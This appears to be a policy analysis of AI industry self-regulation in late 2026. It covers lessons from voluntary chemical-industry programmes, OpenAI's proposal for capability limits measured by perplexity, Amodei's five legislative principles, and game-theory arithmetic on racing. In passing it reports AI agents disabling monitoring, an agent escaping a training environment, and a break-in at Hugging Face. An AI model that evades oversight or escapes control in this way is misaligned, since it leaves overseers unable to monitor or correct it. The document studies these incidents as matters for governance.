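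Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. Members may have felt that the programme's good name protected them from scrutiny. The estimate depends on the statistical method, but readers who distrust that method can still take the result as a failure to find any benefit, though not as proof of harm.

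The same two researchers found a very different effect on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same period and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. This 69% drop implies a fall from roughly 4.3 accidents per 100 plants to 1.3.

This is probably because an accident hurts the company as well as its neighbours. It kills employees, stops production and appears on the news, while a little extra toxic air pollution each day does none of these. If so, companies will use a voluntary programme to reduce the harms that embarrass them or cost them money, and will do much less about the rest.

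That is encouraging for part of the accord. Break-ins by AI agents are public, humiliating and expensive, so the six companies have good reason to want fewer of them. Other AI risks are more like pollution. If a company spends too little on understanding whether its models have hidden goals, any harm comes later, and most of it may fall on other people. The case for self-policing is also weaker for loss of control than for chemical accidents. The chemical companies had years of smaller accidents to learn from, but the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

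In the 2000s, the American association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, with repeat audits every few years. It also began to publish data on individual companies' performance. Critics had found both measures missing. The auditors certify that a company has a system for managing pollution, but they don't limit how much it may emit. Most of the research, including all three of these studies, covers the years before certification, so there is much less evidence on whether the stricter programme reduced pollution.

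Research on a similar scheme suggests that outside audits can help even if nobody publishes them. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a plant must pass an independent audit, but it doesn't have to release the results. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified plants reduced their air pollution more than uncertified ones, after accounting for differences between plants that sought certification and those that didn't.

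Like ISO 14001, the accord has outside audits that can stay secret. But ISO 14001 auditors use the same detailed written standard for every company and can refuse to certify a plant that falls short. The AI companies' auditors have no common standard yet and no certificate to withhold.

Supporters of self-policing have a better precedent in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. It keeps its reports confidential, much as the AI companies can, and has a good reputation. But it has always worked alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant. The institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the utility replaced its leaders only after regulators found operators asleep in the control room and ordered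 the plant to shut in 1987.

The Super Intelligence Force has no power to shut down a data centre or stop the release of a model. The threat behind the accord is legislation, which the signers themselves mention. That threat will become more credible when the new Democratic Congress meets in January, the same month as the second set of deadlines.

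## The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the White House Accord, called for much stricter limits than it contains. OpenAI wanted frontier developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to pass a law letting officials stop a company from releasing or even training a model. Neither proposal is binding, though Anthropic says it already follows a milder version of its proposal.

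### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman, who signed OpenAI's essay, propose two principles. First, there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

Most safety pledges are about models that misbehave or that people misuse, but Altman and Brockman also worry about perfectly aligned AI. Even then, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Suppose a government's aligned AI adviser recommends a new tax system for reasons that no official can follow, and the system works. After twenty such successes,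 few ministers would dare to reject the next recommendation. The AI would then be governing in practice, even though people could still switch it off.

They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A model whose written reasoning no longer matched its behaviour would presumably fail. This threshold may not be far away, since OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents had disabled monitoring.

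According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman's essay gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check that companies respect it and sets no penalty for a company that doesn't. The essay leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future, but it hasn't described any test result that would make it give up the attempt.

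### Perplexity as a yardstick

Eight days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for measuring progress with a metric called perplexity and published the company's own scores (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how good those predictions were:

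perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the text's first token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. On average, the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

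The average before the last step, 1.386 here, is called the log-perplexity, or loss. "Pretraining loss" is the loss after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki considers this stage the main source of a model's intelligence and sees most other techniques as ways of using that intelligence.

OpenAI published scores for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The last column below converts their figures, assuming natural logarithms. For example, 1 − exp(−0.156) is about 0.14.

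| Period | Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Yearly fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | About 2% |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | About 14% |

If a model had a perplexity of 4, its successor a year later would have a perplexity of 3.91 at the earlier rate and 3.42 at the recent rate. The fitted lines imply that OpenAI made more progress on this measure between February and November 2026 than in the previous three years.

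The results for individual models show why the number can't be the only limit. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, mainly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

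Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each, but one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.23, and the second a loss of 1.0 and a perplexity of 2.72. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. But the companies would also need a test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI concedes that its sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

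Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's plan might work. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. As Lorica notes, companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit was loosened.

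Perplexity still has an advantage over the thresholds in current law, which count the operations used in training. If a company trains equally good models with a tenth of the computation, they may fall below California's threshold, but their perplexity scores won't get worse. The bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't match OpenAI's first principle. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, so a perplexity score doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at science, persuasion or politics. Somebody would have to use other evidence to decide which score indicates too much capability.

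### Amodei's five principles

Amodei addressed his proposals to legislators rather than to other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. The table compares these principles with Anthropic's current practice. Its sources are the essay, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

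| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
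| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| A speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January |

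Existing laws mostly apply when a company releases a model, which is too late to prevent break-ins by agents during testing. The first principle would make the duty apply earlier. California's requirement for summaries of the risks from internal use comes closest, but the state doesn't require a new assessment before each training run.

The second principle would be the biggest change for the United States. Under SB 53, California can fine a company after it breaks a rule, and under Trump's June order federal testers can give a developer their opinion of a model. Amodei's law would let licensed testers block a developer. For example, if they found that a half-trained model helped with biological weapons and that the company's filters were easy to get past, they could stop the company from continuing until the filters improved. Anthropic's own managers decided on its present pause on releases,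 and they can end it whenever they judge that the filters are good enough.

Amodei models the third principle on bank supervision. Government examiners work inside large banks all year, so a bank can't put things in order just before an inspection. Similarly, an embedded evaluator might notice during a normal workday that someone had switched off a monitor. But unlike bank examiners, who are there by law and report to a regulator, Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

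### The waiting period

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance and each generation speeds up work on the next. Amodei wants to use a delay to keep people involved in that process. Anthropic's version covers any model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training such a model, staff may use it for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step.

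To see what a longer wait would do, suppose that developing the next model takes 120 days of research with the current model's help, and that a new model doubles research speed. If staff must wait 14 days to use the new model, they do 14 days' work with the current model during the wait, then finish the remaining 106 days' work in 53 days, for a total of 67 days.

| Waiting period | Days until the next model, if research is twice as fast | Days until the next model, if research is ten times as fast |
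|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

The rule slows development little while AI gives modest help with building new models, but a great deal once AI does most of the work. A company that depends on each model to build the next can go through at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, however good the models become, but could go through 26 with a 14-day wait. Anthropic's version would therefore slow development only weakly in the situation the rule is meant for, although it obliges the company to work out how to separate safety research from other research. That distinction will be hard to enforce, because a tool for finding a model's hidden mistakes may also help make the next model smarter.

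The effect of the wait would depend on how "significantly more capable" was defined. A company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which triggered the wait. The question already has practical importance, because the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

Anthropic's other steps take more time and staff. It is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if progress on security and alignment is too slow. He says no incident caused the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In January, an outsider could check roughly whether the delay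 happened. But Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

### Why a careful company loses ground

Both proposals rest on the argument that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage without removing the danger, because its rivals carry on. OpenAI cites its own decision in September 2026 to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and Brockman say the company did this "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Amodei says much the same of Anthropic's delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

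The argument can be made precise with two equally good companies that each choose whether to be careful or to race. The table shows what one company gains from each choice, in arbitrary units, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |
| The company races and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. With the penalty, each company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both are careful and get 3 each.

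To deter racing, the penalty must be larger than the gain from it, which is 1 here, and larger still if the company might escape the penalty. If racing would earn a company $10 billion and the chance of getting caught is one in two, the fine must exceed $20 billion. SB 53's fine of $1 million per violation is far smaller. A power to block a release deters racing by removing the gain instead.

A verified agreement can also work without a fine. If each company can see within days that the other has started to race, and will respond by racing too, neither can keep the 4 that comes from racing against a careful rival for long. Each is then choosing between 3, if both stay careful, and 2, if both race. The lack of a checker in OpenAI's proposal therefore matters a great deal, because a company that can't see what its rival is doing has to guess, and the rival can easily promise to be careful and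 still race.

The table may exaggerate the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down this autumn, though no law required it. OpenAI acted after an escape, when another incident could have brought more lawsuits and investigations, so racing may have looked less profitable than usual. Anthropic says it wasn't responding to an incident. Investors didn't seem to mind its delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, though one morning is weak evidence. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of what the delay will cost, and OpenAI hasn't said what its pause cost.

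The figures are also based on the assumption that both companies think racing is dangerous. A company that expects to win safely would give racing a higher number, and a chipmaker that sells to all the racers may have little reason to want any of them to slow down. The response to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned of a commercial "race to the bottom", roughly fits this. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

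Employees raised the issue before their chief executives did. In July, 1,134 staff at frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint statement. Constantin lists it among the earlier calls that OpenAI's proposal builds on. Staff at different companies face a version of the same problem, since a researcher who objects alone risks their career and changes little. Over a thousand people acting together are harder to ignore, and a company that needs scarce researchers can't easily replace them. But they are no more able than the public to make a company keep a promise about its pace.

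### Self-interest and the leaked draft bill

An obvious suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that suit them. A company with tens of billions in revenue can afford licensed testers, embedded evaluators and months of waiting, but these could ruin a newcomer about to catch up. In the conservative magazine *National Review*, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors, and reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

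The suspicion about newcomers is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A common capability limit would also hurt the leaders most, because they would have to stop there while everyone else caught up. Suspicion about the details is better founded, because a company that helps write a law can make it easy to comply with.

A confidential draft bill gives some idea of what Anthropic had in mind in October. The company had been showing it to members of Congress, and Politico obtained it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,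 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing. The companies could pay these evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

The damage thresholds resemble California's, but requiring the danger to be "imminent" makes the power to intervene hard to use. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have met that requirement. Strong evidence that a model had hidden goals would not meet it either if the likely harm was a year away, yet for loss of control the best time to act may be well before the danger is imminent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* pointed out that the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

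The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said it reflected proposals the company had made since June. Six weeks after the draft, Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei may have changed his mind after the midterm elections or the criticism of Anthropic in October. Or he may think the two positions are consistent, since "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for some preemption, though only a bill's text would show how much.

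Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the federal floor and the position on lawsuits, but he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that its standards would be inadequate even if every company copied them.

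### China and the shortage of inspectors

Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is six to twelve months at most. If each new model doubled the speed of research, as in the example above, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back 30 to 45 days per model. Over a year of continuous development, that adds up to four or five months. If Chinese companies automated their research just as well and didn't wait, they could close most of a six-month gap in a year.

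Amodei proposes slowing China down as well by tightening controls on chip exports, and he backs three bills in Congress to do this. He also wants talks with China on safety, and welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Whether the lead is large enough depends on the export controls working. If they fail, Congress would have to choose between keeping the waiting period and keeping the lead, and Amodei's essay contains an argument for each.

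Governments may also lack the staff to do this work. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, and it doesn't have to approve training runs in advance. An understaffed American agency could delay a safe model for months, or approve a dangerous one because it had no time to examine it properly. Amodei would allow licensed private firms to do the testing, which would ease the shortage. But these firms, like the auditors in Illinois, would want repeat business from the companies they check, unless the government chose and paid them. OpenAI's yardstick would take less work to check, since an inspector with access to a model could measure its perplexity on a fixed text fairly quickly. Experts would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

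### The British plan for a G20 compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own proposal on the same day. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI was approaching the point where it could build itself without human control, and said that people must always retain control over AI systems. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

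- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second guardrail is close to what the companies have been promising since 2023. The third would go further than the accord if the experts answered to governments rather than to company directors, but Burnham hasn't said they would. Britain has offered its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those with no testers of their own. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

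G20 declarations depend on consensus and have no legal force, so a G20 compact would be a voluntary pledge by governments. Each country would still have to pass a law before it could fine a developer or block a model. The G20's one advantage over an agreement among American companies is that China is a member.
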